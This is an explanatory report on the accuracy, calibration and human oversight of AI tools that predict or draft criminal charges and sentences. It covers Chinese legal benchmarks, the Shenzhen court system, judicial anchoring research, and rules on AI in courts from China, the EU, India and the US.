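Models that each answer consistently can also contradict each other. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which researchers asked five models whether someone should break a contract for a better deal if the other side would be fully compensated. GPT-5 advised breaking it 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. Either model would do very well on a repeatability test, but the advice a court received would depend almost entirely on which one it had bought.

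In criminal sentencing, a consistent error does more harm as the number of cases grows. The steady system in the first table treats like defendants alike, but it adds six months to every sentence. If courts followed it for 1,000 defendants, they would impose 500 extra years of prison. The unsteady system's errors would also do harm, but some sentences would be too short and others too long, and two lawyers comparing similar cases might notice. When human judges disagree, an appeal court can see from their conflicting decisions that a question needs settling. If every court used the same steady system, there would be no conflicting decisions to expose the error.

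## How errors combine, and whether software or judges catch them

An error in one part of a judgment often causes errors in the parts that follow. The article of the code sets the statutory range, and the prison term normally has to fall within it, so a model that picks the wrong article, or the wrong paragraph of the right one, will usually start from the wrong range.

*JPO* includes a case in which the sentencing range depends on which paragraph of Article 234 applies. In a quarrel over two felled trees, a man named Liu struck Mo on the forehead with the back of a sickle. The blow fractured Mo's skull, but forensic examiners graded the injuries as minor. Liu's family paid compensation, Mo forgave him, and the court imposed five months. Article 234 allows up to three years for a minor injury and three to ten years for a serious one. A model that overlooked the grading and treated the fractured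 skull as a serious injury would start from at least three years. It would still name the right charge and article, and would be scored as correct on both.

The *JPO* model still made errors after its special training. In 25.3% of them, it chose the correct charge but the wrong sentencing band, and in 21.6% it confused similar charges. The most common error, at 27.5%, was leaving out secondary articles.

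A wrong charge doesn't always change the prison term much. In one example from *AR-BENCH*, a court sentenced a man to three years and six months and a fine of 5,000 yuan for contract fraud. *AR-BENCH* changed the conviction to ordinary fraud and used the punishment from a similar real case, which was three years and nine months and a fine of 80,000 yuan. This added only three months to the prison term but made the fine 16 times as large. By contrast, Gemini 3.1 Pro's corruption charge against the village officer would have led to a sentence in a case where the prosecutors saw no crime.

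### How often everything is right

Separate scores for charges, articles and terms don't show how often a system gets all three right in the same case. Suppose a system gets the charge right in 95% of cases, gets the article right in 90% and predicts an acceptable term in 60%. If the errors are independent, it gets all three right in 51.3% of cases (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60).

Now suppose the errors cluster. Every case with a wrong charge also has a wrong article, and the two match each other. The term is acceptable in 585 of the 900 cases with the right article and in only 15 of the other 100. The separate scores are the same as before, but the combined results differ:

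| Number of cases | Independent errors | Clustered errors |
|---|---|---|
| Charge, article and term all right | 513 | 585 |
| Charge or article wrong | 145 | 100 |
| One of the two wrong, the other right | 140 | 50 |
| Charge, article and term all wrong | 2 | About 42 |

When errors cluster, more cases are fully correct, but the remaining errors are harder to find. A simple program can compare the charge with the article and flag a mismatch. This check would catch nearly all of the 145 faulty cases if errors were independent, but only half of the 100 if they were clustered, because in the other half the wrong charge fits the wrong article. Real systems are probably closer to the clustered case, since most articles on the usual lists define a single offence.

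Published studies seldom report how often a model gets every step right in the same case. For *JPO*, three legal experts rated each step of the model's reasoning in 800 cases. They found the facts satisfactory in 88% of cases, the choice of article in 81%, the charge in 77% and the sentence in 70%. If the failures were independent, all four steps would be satisfactory in 38% of cases. The true share could be anywhere from 16% to 70%, depending on how the failures overlap, and calculating it would require the ratings for individual cases.

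### When each step feeds the next

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of loss in Chinese civil cases in *JurisBench*. They split lawsuits over traffic accidents into nine tasks, from naming the type of claim to identifying the court that would hear an appeal. They first gave ten models the correct results of all the earlier tasks before each new one. They then had the two strongest, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Instruct, work through each case using their own earlier answers, and ended the case as soon as a model scored zero on any task.

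The table shows the scores with correct inputs on the simplest cases, and where the unassisted runs first failed:

| Task | Gemini 3 Pro, score | Gemini 3 Pro, first failures | Qwen3, score | Qwen3, first failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of claim | 0.98 | 3.3% | 0.98 | 2.7% |
| Disputed issues | 0.68 | 50.6% | 0.80 | 23.0% |
| Relevant facts | 0.92 | 17.6% | 0.89 | 37.4% |
| Applicable articles | 0.54 | 1.6% | 0.34 | 7.2% |
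| Appeal court | 0.67 | 13.9% | 0.66 | 22.5% |
| The other four tasks | 0.69 to 0.92 | 13.0% | 0.60 to 0.92 | 7.2% |

The models scored lowest on articles of law, but few cases failed at that step, because one correct article among several is enough to avoid a score of zero. Most failed earlier, when the model had to work out what the parties disagreed about and which facts mattered. Tests that start from settled facts leave out much of this work.

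By the last task, the combined score was 7.22% for Gemini 3 Pro and 5.12% for Qwen3. These figures exclude cases that had already failed, so the scores for all cases must be lower. The combined score multiplies nine scores, several of which measure how closely the model's text resembles the court's, so it isn't the percentage of judgments that were correct. A model that scored 90% on every task would get a combined score of 39%, even if a judge could have used everything it wrote. Some failures came from naming the wrong appeal court, which has no effect on who wins.

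*JurisBench* is therefore better evidence of which steps go wrong than of how many judgments would be wrong. A criminal case does not centre on a claim for damages, and a system that predicts only the charge, article and prison term has fewer steps that can go wrong.

### Training the steps to agree

One response to this problem is to reward a model when its steps fit together. *JPO*, from August 2026, does this with three scores:

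- **Facts and article:** a simple statistical program estimates from past cases how likely the article is, given the facts.
- **Article and charge:** a table gives two points if the article directly governs the charge, one if the link is indirect and none otherwise.
- **Charge and term:** the predicted term is compared with past terms for the same charge, and scores highest near their average.

The average of the three is part of the training reward and also measures consistency. With ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.68 for consistency and 0.87 for charges. After full *JPO* training, it scored 0.81 and 0.93.

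Other parts of the training also contributed to those gains. When the researchers removed only the consistency reward from the training of a smaller model with three billion parameters, consistency fell from 0.79 to 0.68, but the charge score fell only from 0.92 to 0.91 and the article score from 0.93 to 0.92. The reward made the steps agree far more often but made few more charges correct, and its clearest benefit was for prison terms.

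A model can also earn much of this reward with a wrong answer. If it wrongly applies the corruption article to the village officer, it can add a corruption charge and a typical corruption sentence, and all three will agree. Only the score that compares the article with the facts could reveal the mistake, and the program that computes that score relies on word statistics, which are poorly suited to deciding whether a village officer counts as a state functionary.

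Checking whether the answer changes when a decisive fact does is a better test than the consistency score. Legal collaborators edited one such fact in each of 500 cases, for example the grade of an injury or the quantity of drugs. The article, charge or sentence changed in the legally expected direction in 43% of cases with the original Qwen2.5-7B, 61% after ordinary fine-tuning and 83% after *JPO* training. The *JPO*-trained model still failed to respond properly to the edited fact in about one case in six.

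The model was trained on cases with one defendant. On cases with several charges, its charge score fell from 0.93 to 0.84 and its consistency from 0.81 to 0.70. With several defendants, the scores were 0.72 and 0.56. Ordinary fine-tuning did worse in both settings.

### Finding errors in finished judgments

Software could also check finished judgments. *AR-BENCH*, from January 2026, tests this with 8,700 annotated Chinese judgments and six kinds of inserted error. A model has to detect whether a judgment contains an error, identify whether the error concerns the charge, the prison term or the fine, and correct it. For the correction task, the prompt includes the kind of error.

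| Model | Detection accuracy | Classification accuracy | Correction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 92.3% | 93.9% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 92.0% | 94.8% | 74.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 86.4% | 89.4% | 50.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.8% | 71.1% | 55.7% |
| LawLLM-7B | 26.3% | 39.9% | 31.3% |

The best detection score is less impressive than it looks, because giving the same answer every time would score about 80%. The published accuracy, precision and recall are consistent only if about 80% of the judgments in the detection test belong to one class, either sound or altered. By the same calculation, Kimi-K2-Thinking, which had the best score, recognised about 98% of the larger class but only 71% of the smaller one. Qwen3-Max was slightly less accurate overall but more balanced, at 94% and 86%.

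Correction, the last of the three steps, is the weakest. If Qwen3-Max's failures at each step were independent, it would detect, classify and correct only 60% to 66% of the wrong judgments. Detection alone may be enough for a court, because a judge can write the correction.

The models were fairly good at detecting errors in charges and prison terms, but much worse with fines, especially those that the law sets as a multiple of the money involved. They could usually replace a wrong charge with the right one, but often failed to add a charge that the judgment had left out.

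A case about illegal lending shows why errors in fines are hard to detect. A bank manager helped a man named Lin borrow money and lend it at a higher rate. Lin collected 300,000 yuan in interest, and the manager received 80,000. The law allows a fine of one to five times the illegal gains. The court fined the manager 160,000 yuan, and the researchers changed this to 432,171. The changed fine is unlawful because it is 5.4 times the manager's own gains, but it is only 1.1 times the pair's combined gains. To detect the error, a model has to compare the fine with the manager's gains alone.

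### Why real errors are harder to find

Some of the inserted errors are easier to spot than real ones. In a money-laundering case, the researchers raised the sentence from six months to four years and seven months. The facts given to the model still included the prosecutors' recommendation of less than a year, so comparing the two numbers would be enough to raise suspicion. When the researchers removed a confession from the reasoning, they sometimes left a broken sentence behind. The altered judgment against a drunk taxi driver refers to revoking his probation, which the facts don't mention. A model could detect each of these errors without knowing much law.

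Qwen3-Max detected errors with 97.1% accuracy when the researchers altered only the ruling and left the court's correct reasoning in place, and with 94.6% accuracy when they altered both. The lower figure is more relevant because a judge who makes a real mistake normally writes reasons that support it. Adding the text of the cited articles reduced accuracy by one or two percentage points in both settings.

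People did better than Qwen3-Max on a sample of 150 judgments. They classified every error correctly, while the model's macro-F1 was 0.92. On correction, they scored 0.70 and the model scored 0.54. Their macro-F1 on detection was 0.495, probably because every judgment in the sample belonged to one class, which caps the score at 0.5. If so, they were right about 98% of the time and Qwen3-Max about 94%. If the participants were the graduate students who had inserted the errors, they knew what to look for, and an ordinary judge might do worse.

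Appeals can test models on real disagreements between courts. *AppellateGen* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) matched 7,351 first-instance judgments from Chinese courts with the decisions on appeal. A model read the first judgment and any new facts, then predicted whether the appeal court would uphold that judgment. Qwen3-235B had the best score, 67.2%, when it identified the disputed issues and looked up the law before predicting. It scored 61.4% without those steps.

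Appeal courts upheld 89.3% of the judgments in the collection. If the test cases had the same mix, predicting "upheld" every time would have been right far more often than any of the models. An appeal court can also consider new evidence, so not every reversal means that the first judge made a mistake. Even so, the gap between 92% on inserted errors and 67% on real appeals is a good reason not to treat 92% as the accuracy of a working review system.

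### Why most alarms would be false

Even accurate software raises mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 judgments are wrong, and a program flags 90% of the wrong judgments (its sensitivity) and passes 90% of the sound ones (its specificity). It would flag 18 wrong judgments and 98 sound ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong judgments | 18 | 2 | 20 |
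| Sound judgments | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 alarms, or 16%, are right. At the rates estimated for Qwen3-Max above, 21% of its alarms would be right if most judgments in the test were sound, or 12% if most were altered.

The program could still be useful, because the 116 files it flags include 18 wrong judgments, while 116 files picked at random would contain two or three. But someone has to read all 116 carefully to find them, and after dozens of false alarms, a busy reviewer may start to dismiss the flags.

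Raising the program's specificity to about 98%, with the same sensitivity, would make half of its alarms correct. Using it only where errors are more common could do the same. If 100 of 1,000 appealed judgments are wrong, the original program raises 90 correct alarms and 90 false ones.

### Confidence and abstention

A system could avoid some errors by abstaining, which means leaving a case to a person when its confidence is too low. This works only if its confidence is informative. A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 of every 100 predictions made with 80% confidence are correct. The expected calibration error measures how far a system is from this. Researchers often calculate it by grouping predictions into ten bands of confidence and finding the difference between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each band. They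 then average the differences, giving more weight to bands with more cases. A system that is 90% confident every time and right 75% of the time has an expected calibration error of 0.15.

*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) tested two 2026 models on 200 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, which had found a violation in half of them. The calibration error was 0.16 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.21 for GPT-5.5, so a judge who saw "90% likely" from either model would need to discount it. Both models ranked cases by likelihood of a violation no better than a program that counts words.

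Combining the models' scores for each paragraph with standard formulas for weighing evidence raised the error to about 0.46. The formulas assumed that 89.8% of cases were violations, as in the training data, but only 50% of the test cases were. Confidence figures can therefore be badly misleading when a court's cases differ from those used to set up the system.

Saka also tested abstention with a method called conformal prediction, which uses past cases with known outcomes to set a threshold, then lists every outcome that remains plausible for a new case. The system answers if the list contains only one outcome and passes the case to a person if it contains both. With a target of 90%, the list included the true outcome in 91% to 92% of cases for the two language models. The method can guarantee the target rate on average, but only if the new cases resemble the past ones.

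In a test on 1,000 cases, a tuned version was right in 96.8% of the cases it answered, and it sent a person 96.3% of the cases it would have got wrong. Wrong answers that escaped review made up 0.5% of all cases. These figures imply that the system answered only about one case in six and left the rest to people, which is mainly how abstention reduced errors. The results come from the word-counting program because the language models scored only 200 cases. Saka also works for a company that sells legal AI.

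Another way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model for one. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* did this with 60 cases on Indian contract law in early 2026. GPT-5.2 gave a wrong answer with a stated confidence of at least 9 out of 10 in 6.7% of cases, Perplexity in 15.0% and Meta AI in 31.7%. Meta AI's average stated confidence was 9.1, so the figure would have been little help in picking out doubtful cases. The instructions required the models to answer as senior judges and give a definite verdict, which may have made them sound more certain.

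Neither study covers Chinese charges or prison terms, for which published calibration figures are hard to find. A court could produce its own figures by recording a system's confidence on several hundred decided cases. For prison terms, a useful prediction would be a range, such as 30 to 42 months, and the court would check how often the actual sentence fell inside it.

### How a suggested number affects a sentence

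When software lets an error through, only the judge is left to catch it, and rules that require human review depend on the judge doing so. Anchoring and automation bias are the two main reasons to doubt that a judge will catch the error. Anchoring is the tendency of a person's estimate to move towards a number they have just seen, even if they know it is irrelevant. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough.

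The evidence for anchoring in sentencing is strong. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes a 2006 study in which experienced legal professionals adjusted their sentences towards random numbers. In one experiment, they rolled two dice to get the number. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, cites further experiments on anchoring in judges and a study that found it in real sentencing decisions. A recommended prison term seems far more relevant than a dice roll, so it would probably influence judges at least as much.

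Software that reviews a judge's draft may have the same weakness. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* gave a version of the dice task to an AI model called Jev, which chose a sentence between three and nine months. For totals of five or more, its average sentence generally rose with the total. A program that sees the judge's draft term could therefore predict a term closer to it and report agreement. The check would be safer if the program predicted the term before seeing the draft.

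Researchers can measure the pull of advice by recording a person's answer before and after they see it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a measure called the weight of advice, which for a prison term is:

weight of advice = (final term − first term) ÷ (advised term − first term)

Suppose a judge in the Hunan timber case first thinks of 36 months, sees a recommendation of 18 and settles on 30. The weight of advice is (30 − 36) ÷ (18 − 36) = 0.33, so the judge has moved a third of the way towards the recommendation. The same change would be welcome if the advice were right and the judge's first thought wrong. The paper defines appropriate reliance as following good advice and rejecting bad advice, so an experiment that measures it has to include both kinds of advice.

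Some measures of automation bias don't separate careless agreement from agreement with good recommendations. In an experiment on parole decisions, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI's recommendation. A participant might agree with 90% of recommendations out of carelessness or because the recommendations are good.

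The most useful experiment would give judges a recommended prison term, sometimes a deliberately wrong one, and measure how much it changed the sentences they gave. Studies of this kind are hard to find. The dice experiments show that an arbitrary number can shift a sentence, but they can't show how much more or less a judge would trust a number from a court's own software.

### Judges who ignore the software

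Judges may also disregard such advice. The evidence comes from American risk assessment tools, which estimate whether a defendant will miss a court date or reoffend if released before trial. Release decisions differ from sentencing, because a judge choosing between release and detention can't move a third of the way towards the advice.

*If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) interviewed eight judges who used a pretrial tool and showed them explanations of how its output would change if certain facts were different. After extra training, the four judges in the second round could all summarise what the explanations meant, but their decisions stayed the same. Judges said they did not follow the tool closely. The researchers warn that it could still affect them without their noticing, and one judge reported being asked to defer to it. Eight judges are too few to show how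 common these attitudes or experiences are.

These findings are compatible with the research on anchoring. A judge who first thought of 36 months can reject a recommendation of 60 as too harsh and still impose 42. In a record of overrides this would look like independence, even though the recommendation added six months to the sentence.

Frequent agreement between judges and a tool does not prove that the tool has much influence. Suppose judges agreed with a tool in 70% of cases. If they would have made the decision it recommended in 68% of cases without seeing its advice, the tool had little effect, but if that figure were only 40%, its effect was large.

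Judges who override a system can also replace good recommendations with worse ones. Suppose software recommends a sentence in 1,000 cases and is wrong in 100. A judge reviews every case, corrects 60 of the wrong recommendations, and replaces 45 of the 900 good ones with something worse. The court still ends up with 85 wrong sentences. Judges can make errors of this kind. In Klerman and Spamann's car accident experiment, which Posner and Saran repeated with language models, federal judges followed the law in only about half of their decisions, though not every departure was necessarily a mistake.

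People may check AI output more carefully after finding errors in it. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* surveyed 380 Indian law students on how often they checked AI-supplied citations. Those who had come across invented citations several times rated their checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. But students who check more will also find more invented citations, so the cause could run the other way. Reviewers also won't learn to be careful from a real article of law that doesn't apply, or a prison term from the wrong range, unless an appeal or a second reader exposes the error.

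How much a judge adds to an error-checking program depends on whether the judge still reads the files that the program passes. In the base-rate example, the program flags 18 of the 20 wrong judgments. Suppose a judge working alone would miss eight of the 20. If the judge reads every file with the same care, and always finds the error when an alarm is correct, about one wrong judgment gets through. If the judge reads only the flagged files and still misses 40% of the errors in them, about nine get through, which is more than the eight that would get through without the program.

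## How courts use such systems and what the rules require

Chinese courts have already used language models in hundreds of thousands of cases. The best-documented system, in Shenzhen, reads case files, prepares hearings and drafts the judgment once the judge has decided, but officially it does not predict charges or prison terms. A few other tools do suggest a sentence or show what courts imposed in similar cases. Most of the rules for such systems make the judge responsible for the result, and none of those described below sets a minimum accuracy.

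### The Shenzhen system, step by step

Shenzhen is a city of about 18 million people in southern China, and its courts closed 773,828 cases in 2025. Its intermediate court, which sits above the district courts, began work on the system in 2023 with a Chinese AI company. 第一财经's *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026), an interview with the legal scholar Liu Zhuang, reports that the court assigned 11 judges to the project full time, to work much like product managers. The developers further trained a leading Chinese language model on statutes, judgments, legal scholarship and answers to legal questions.

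The system went live for all civil and commercial cases on 28 June 2024, and by June 2026 judges had used it in more than 600,000 cases. The court later added administrative and criminal cases. It has also upgraded the underlying models several times, so experience from 2024 may not apply to the current version.

The Shenzhen courts gave their own account in a white paper of 23 September 2026, which 吴 (2026) summarises in *从辅助办案到数智原生*. The system covers more than 90% of case types and performs these steps:

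1. **Filing.** It checks whether an application to open a case meets the requirements. It has checked more than 1.3 million.
2. **Reading the file.** It extracts the parties, dates, amounts and evidence, and builds an index for the judge to check and correct. The white paper says that work that could take a whole day now takes less than an hour in some cases.
3. **Preparing the hearing.** It proposes a list of disputed issues and an outline for the hearing, and supplies the relevant law.
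4. **Drafting.** After the judge has settled the facts, the law and the outcome, it drafts the document.

In a case like Deng's timber fraud, the system could list the 50,000 yuan, the confession and the compensation, and draft reasons for a sentence of 36 months, but the judge would first have to choose that sentence.

Liu and Li (2025), in *How do judges use large language models?*, found that judges in the court they studied make an initial decision, have the model write reasoning to support it, and then revise the text. In the interview, Liu predicted that this pattern would last at least ten years, partly because models can't yet weigh complex evidence and partly because the judge remains responsible for the judgment. The second reason would still apply if models became much better at weighing evidence.

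This design avoids the errors in predicted charges and prison terms that most tests measure, but the model's draft may justify a judge's mistake. If the judge in Deng's case had overlooked the Hunan threshold and chosen 18 months, a model told to justify that term might have written a convincing argument for it. Liu worries that such drafts could entrench a judge's errors and biases, although an experiment that Liu and Li ran with real judges gave mixed evidence.

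The system may also catch some mistakes. According to a 2025 fact sheet by the Hong Kong legislature's secretariat, *深圳市使用人工智能輔助政務情況*, it compares the material in a case and prompts the judge to resolve doubtful points. The fact sheet doesn't cover how often these prompts are correct.

### What the court has published about results

The published accounts give no accuracy figure for the Shenzhen court system. The figure of nearly 90% in the Hong Kong fact sheet is for a different program, a chatbot that answers the public's questions about city services.

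Liu says that the risk of invented facts is very low and that the model hardly ever invents an article of law, because it looks provisions up in an official database. Liu bases this partly on what judges have reported and gives no error rate. Liu's claim also doesn't cover how often the system cites a real article that does not apply, which was by far the more common error in the Taiwanese test.

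The courts have published much more about how often judges use the system:

| | By March 2025 | By 31 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Case files read | 170,000 | 609,000 |
| Documents drafted | 160,000 | 678,000 |
| Tasks completed | 4.74 million | 35.45 million |

By the later date, judges had used the system in more than 700,000 cases. The total does not show how many were criminal, but most were probably civil, since the criminal module came later. The counts also do not show how much of each draft the judges kept. The system records its own analysis and the points at which the judge decides, so the court could compare each draft with the signed judgment to see how often judges changed an article, a fact or a conclusion.

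The court also reports that each judge closed an average of 744 cases in 2025, 249 more than in 2024. Zheng notes in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* that the 2025 average is 261 more than that of Guangdong, the province that includes Shenzhen. According to the white paper, the appeal rate fell by 48% over the same period, and the rate at which higher courts changed judgments or sent them back fell by 65%.

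These last two figures come closest to measuring quality, but they are hard to interpret. If both rates are shares of all closed cases, appeals fell to 52% of their earlier level and successful appeals to 35%. The chance that an appeal succeeded then fell by about a third (0.35 ÷ 0.52 = 0.67), much less than the 65% fall in successful appeals. People also decide whether to appeal for reasons other than the quality of the judgment, such as cost. The white paper also partly credits other reforms, including specialised trial teams and better case management. A comparison with similar courts that did not have the system in those years would give a better estimate of what the software contributed.

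Little evidence comes from outside the court. Liu interviewed about twenty judges and developers between July and November 2024. Judges who handled small loans saw little use for the system, because such cases need little reasoning. In complex cases, one judge found the system of limited help, but some who handle company disputes often used it to draft their reasoning. Liu has since co-written guidelines with the court, and so is not a fully independent observer.

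Other researchers could compare judgments from before and after the launch, but only if courts publish them. Chinese courts posted 19.2 million judgments online in 2020, about 5 million in 2023 and about 11 million in 2025. Liu wants the courts to publish all their judgments.

### Who answers for a Shenzhen judgment

The judge is responsible for a wrong sentence, even when the court uses such a system. Under rules of the Supreme People's Court, judges answer for the quality of their cases for life, and the Shenzhen court says that a judge reviews and decides at every stage. A security officer can veto uses of the system, but this power protects the system's safety and does not shift responsibility away from the judge.

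In May 2026, the court and three research institutions issued *Application Guidelines for Agent Technology in the Judicial Field*, which Liu co-wrote. The guidelines cover AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out several steps on their own. Agents may not offer "judgment suggestions" or generate a conclusion at one click, and the software should block such requests. If a judge asked what sentence Deng should get, the agent would not suggest one.

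The guidelines call for a safety and compliance review of each tool before an agent may use it, and for regular reviews afterwards. They also call for a form of abstention, in which agents stop automatically when their confidence drops below a threshold, but they don't set the threshold or explain how to check whether the confidence figure is reliable. Their stated purpose is reference and guidance, so they do not bind courts elsewhere.

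### Tools that search, check or suggest a sentence

Some official claims about AI in Chinese courts are too broad to show what the software does. Chen's *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system* reports the Supreme People's Court's claim that AI has a role in every verdict, which could mean anything from filing documents to recommending a punishment. China Daily's *SPC launches AI-generated platform to help judges, public* (2024) reports that a national platform holds 320 million pieces of legal data, but this figure doesn't show how the platform is used.

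The Supreme People's Court has built the functions of Shenzhen's AI system into its national case-handling platform. 百姓关注's *深圳建成全球首个AI辅助审判系统* (2026) reports that 23 courts in 11 provinces were testing them by September 2026. A wider rollout is still only planned.

Drafting tools also exist outside this programme. *AI technologies integrate into Chinese people's daily lives at an accelerating pace* (Leng, 2025) describes a civil hearing in Hangzhou that reached a verdict in 20 minutes, after which a language model drafted the judgment and the judge reviewed and signed it. This is a newspaper account of one hearing, and it does not show how many errors the judge found or missed.

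Shanghai's system for criminal cases instead guides police and prosecutors on what evidence to collect and points out gaps in the chain of evidence. It helped with more than 31,000 criminal cases between July 2017 and April 2019, according to China Daily's *Shanghai improves legal practice with intelligent system* (2019). This documents its use in criminal justice, and the system addresses the disputed evidence that most judgment prediction tests leave out. But the figure is again a count of cases and doesn't measure how often the system's warnings were correct.

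A list of Chinese justice tools by Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government includes the Xiao Baogong Intelligent Sentencing Prediction System, whose name suggests it does what the benchmarks test. The list shows that the product exists, but not how often courts use it or how accurate it is.

Taiwan's Judicial Yuan, the body that runs its courts, offers a sentencing information system. A user selects the offence and the relevant sentencing factors, and the system shows the sentences that courts imposed in similar cases. Because the user sees a spread of past sentences rather than a single predicted number, large differences in how courts punished similar conduct remain visible. The results still depend on whether the chosen factors capture what mattered in each case.

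The Malaysian states of Sabah and Sarawak went further in 2020, when their courts began using a tool that recommends sentences for drug possession and rape. Its developers based it on the two states' cases from 2014 to 2019. Judges can depart from its recommendations and sometimes have. It is hard to find published tests that compare either tool's output with sentences decided without it.

### How the rules compare

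The Supreme People's Court set out the main Chinese rules in its 2022 opinions on AI in the courts (*关于规范和加强人工智能司法应用的意见*), a policy document that directs the lower courts. The table compares these rules with the Shenzhen guidelines, the EU's AI Act, interim guidance for US federal courts, and a policy of the High Court of Kerala in India.

| Rule | Minimum accuracy | Testing | Who is responsible |
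|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese opinions, 2022 | None | Systems must be open to testing and review | The judge |
| Shenzhen guidelines, 2026 | None | Review of tools before use and regularly afterwards | The judge |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "Appropriate", with no number | Required before use, against thresholds set in advance | The developer and the court each have duties |
| US interim guidance, 2025 | None | Users check each output | The judge or other user |
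| Kerala policy, 2025 | None | Approved tools only, and users check each output | The judge |

A rule that each output must be checked does not require anyone to test the system. A judge who reads one draft carefully can find an error in it, but cannot tell from that draft whether the system gets a particular kind of case wrong 2% or 20% of the time. Measuring that rate requires running the system on many cases with known answers.

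### China: the judge decides, and a new text is on the way

Under the 2022 opinions, AI may never replace a judge's decision, however advanced the technology becomes, and its results can only serve as a reference. Users may refuse its help or stop using it at any time. The opinions still encourage a wide range of uses, including finding similar cases, helping with decisions in every type of case, drafting documents and warning when a judgment departs from the usual pattern. They are more permissive than the Shenzhen guidelines, which would not allow an agent to suggest a prison term. Under the national opinions, such a suggestion could count as help with a decision.

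The opinions also require that responsible bodies be able to test and verify a system, and that its functions, performance and limits be explained in plain terms when it goes into use. They do not specify which measure of performance to use, which cases to test, or what result is good enough. They also do not clearly require publication, so the Shenzhen court may have unpublished test results that satisfy the opinions.

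In *人工智能司法应用须守住人本底线*, a commentary on these rules, 陈 and 徐 (2026) are especially concerned that a suggested sentencing range could lead to automation bias. They argue that AI output should never be the only or decisive basis for a judgment, and that the people affected should be able to learn about the output and challenge it. The 2022 opinions protect the user's freedom to ignore the system, but they give a defendant no specific right to see the output the judge received.

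New national rules may fill some of these gaps. On 20 November 2026, the Supreme People's Court reported that it was consulting on draft opinions about AI-assisted adjudication. One participant in the consultation proposed testing systems for ethical problems before use, monitoring them while they run and evaluating them objectively afterwards. Another wanted the draft to list its prohibitions in a separate chapter. The participants agreed that courts must put the quality of judgments first and not pursue efficiency alone. These were comments on a draft, so the 2022 opinions still applied at the start of December 2026.

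The court had already issued a different set of AI opinions on 7 September 2026. According to its announcement, those 24 articles cover how judges should decide disputes about AI, such as cases on faked voices or self-driving cars. They do not regulate the courts' own software.

### The European Union: declared accuracy, from December 2027

The AI Act classes a system as high-risk if it helps a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a particular set of facts. This definition would clearly cover software that suggested a charge or a prison term to a judge, but it would not cover software that only anonymises judgments or handles office tasks.

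The Act exempts some systems that would otherwise be on the list if they pose no significant risk, such as those that improve the result of work a person has already finished, or that detect departures from earlier decisions but don't replace or influence the person's assessment without proper human review. A program that flags unusual sentences after the judge has decided might escape most of the duties. A drafting tool like Shenzhen's is a harder case, because reading the draft could change the judge's mind. The exemption doesn't cover any system that profiles individuals.

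The developer of a high-risk system must test it before anyone uses it, against measures and thresholds fixed in advance. The system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and its instructions must state that level and how the developer measured it. These rules require more than the Chinese opinions do, but the developer still has considerable freedom to choose the measure. For prison terms, the developer could report a high log-distance score and leave out how many predictions missed by more than three months.

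The oversight duties deal with the risk that judges follow the software too readily. The developer must design the system so that users can understand its limits, override it and stay alert to automation bias. The court must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that has legal effects for them, a right that Chinese rules do not clearly provide.

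These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year. According to 陈 and 徐, most of the Act's other rules have applied since August 2026, but the duties for listed high-risk systems, including those for courts, now start on 2 December 2027. Until then, a European court that buys a sentencing tool would have to write its own accuracy and testing requirements into the contract.

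### India and the United States: approved tools and personal checks

Kerala's High Court adopted an AI policy for the state's lower courts in July 2025. The policy forbids judges to use AI to reach findings, orders or judgments, so they may not use a tool to suggest a sentence, however accurate it is. For permitted tasks, staff may use only approved tools and must check the results and record each use. These records could help identify which tools cause errors if staff also record their corrections.

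The interim guidance for US federal courts, also from July 2025, allows judges and staff to use and experiment with AI. It warns them against delegating core judicial functions to it, such as deciding cases, and holds them accountable for any work that AI helped to produce. It encourages courts to write their own policies, so practice can differ between courts. Both the Kerala and the US texts predate most current models, so a court should check for later versions before relying on them.

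Some American judges have experimented with generative AI on their own. One describes in Judicature, a journal about the courts, trying it in chambers to summarise evidence and draft factual findings. The judge warns colleagues not to upload confidential material to a tool that might train on it. Following that advice limits what a single judge can learn, since the most realistic test would use real case files.

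In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Ho and Martin (2026) propose a secure environment, run by the judiciary, in which judges can test the newest models. Courts could use it to run each new model on the same set of real files with known outcomes and measure its error rate, which no judge could do by checking drafts one at a time.

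## How reliable a system must be for each use in court

None of these rules sets a minimum accuracy, so a court that wants one has to set its own. The obvious comparison is with judges, because a system that makes mistakes could still be an improvement if judges make more. Nobody can count judges' mistakes directly, but researchers can measure how much judges disagree about similar cases, and courts record how often appeals change a decision.

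### How much judges disagree

The cleanest way to test whether sentencing is consistent is to give many people the same case. In a six-hour exam, candidates for the Polish judiciary each sentence the same offender from a detailed file. Uhl and Pickett (2025) collected several hundred of these sentences. According to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, 54% of the candidates chose a suspended prison term, 30% community service, 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine. For the same theft, punishments included a fine equal to the price of six Big Macs and four months in prison. The candidates' careers depended on the exam, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation for the differences.

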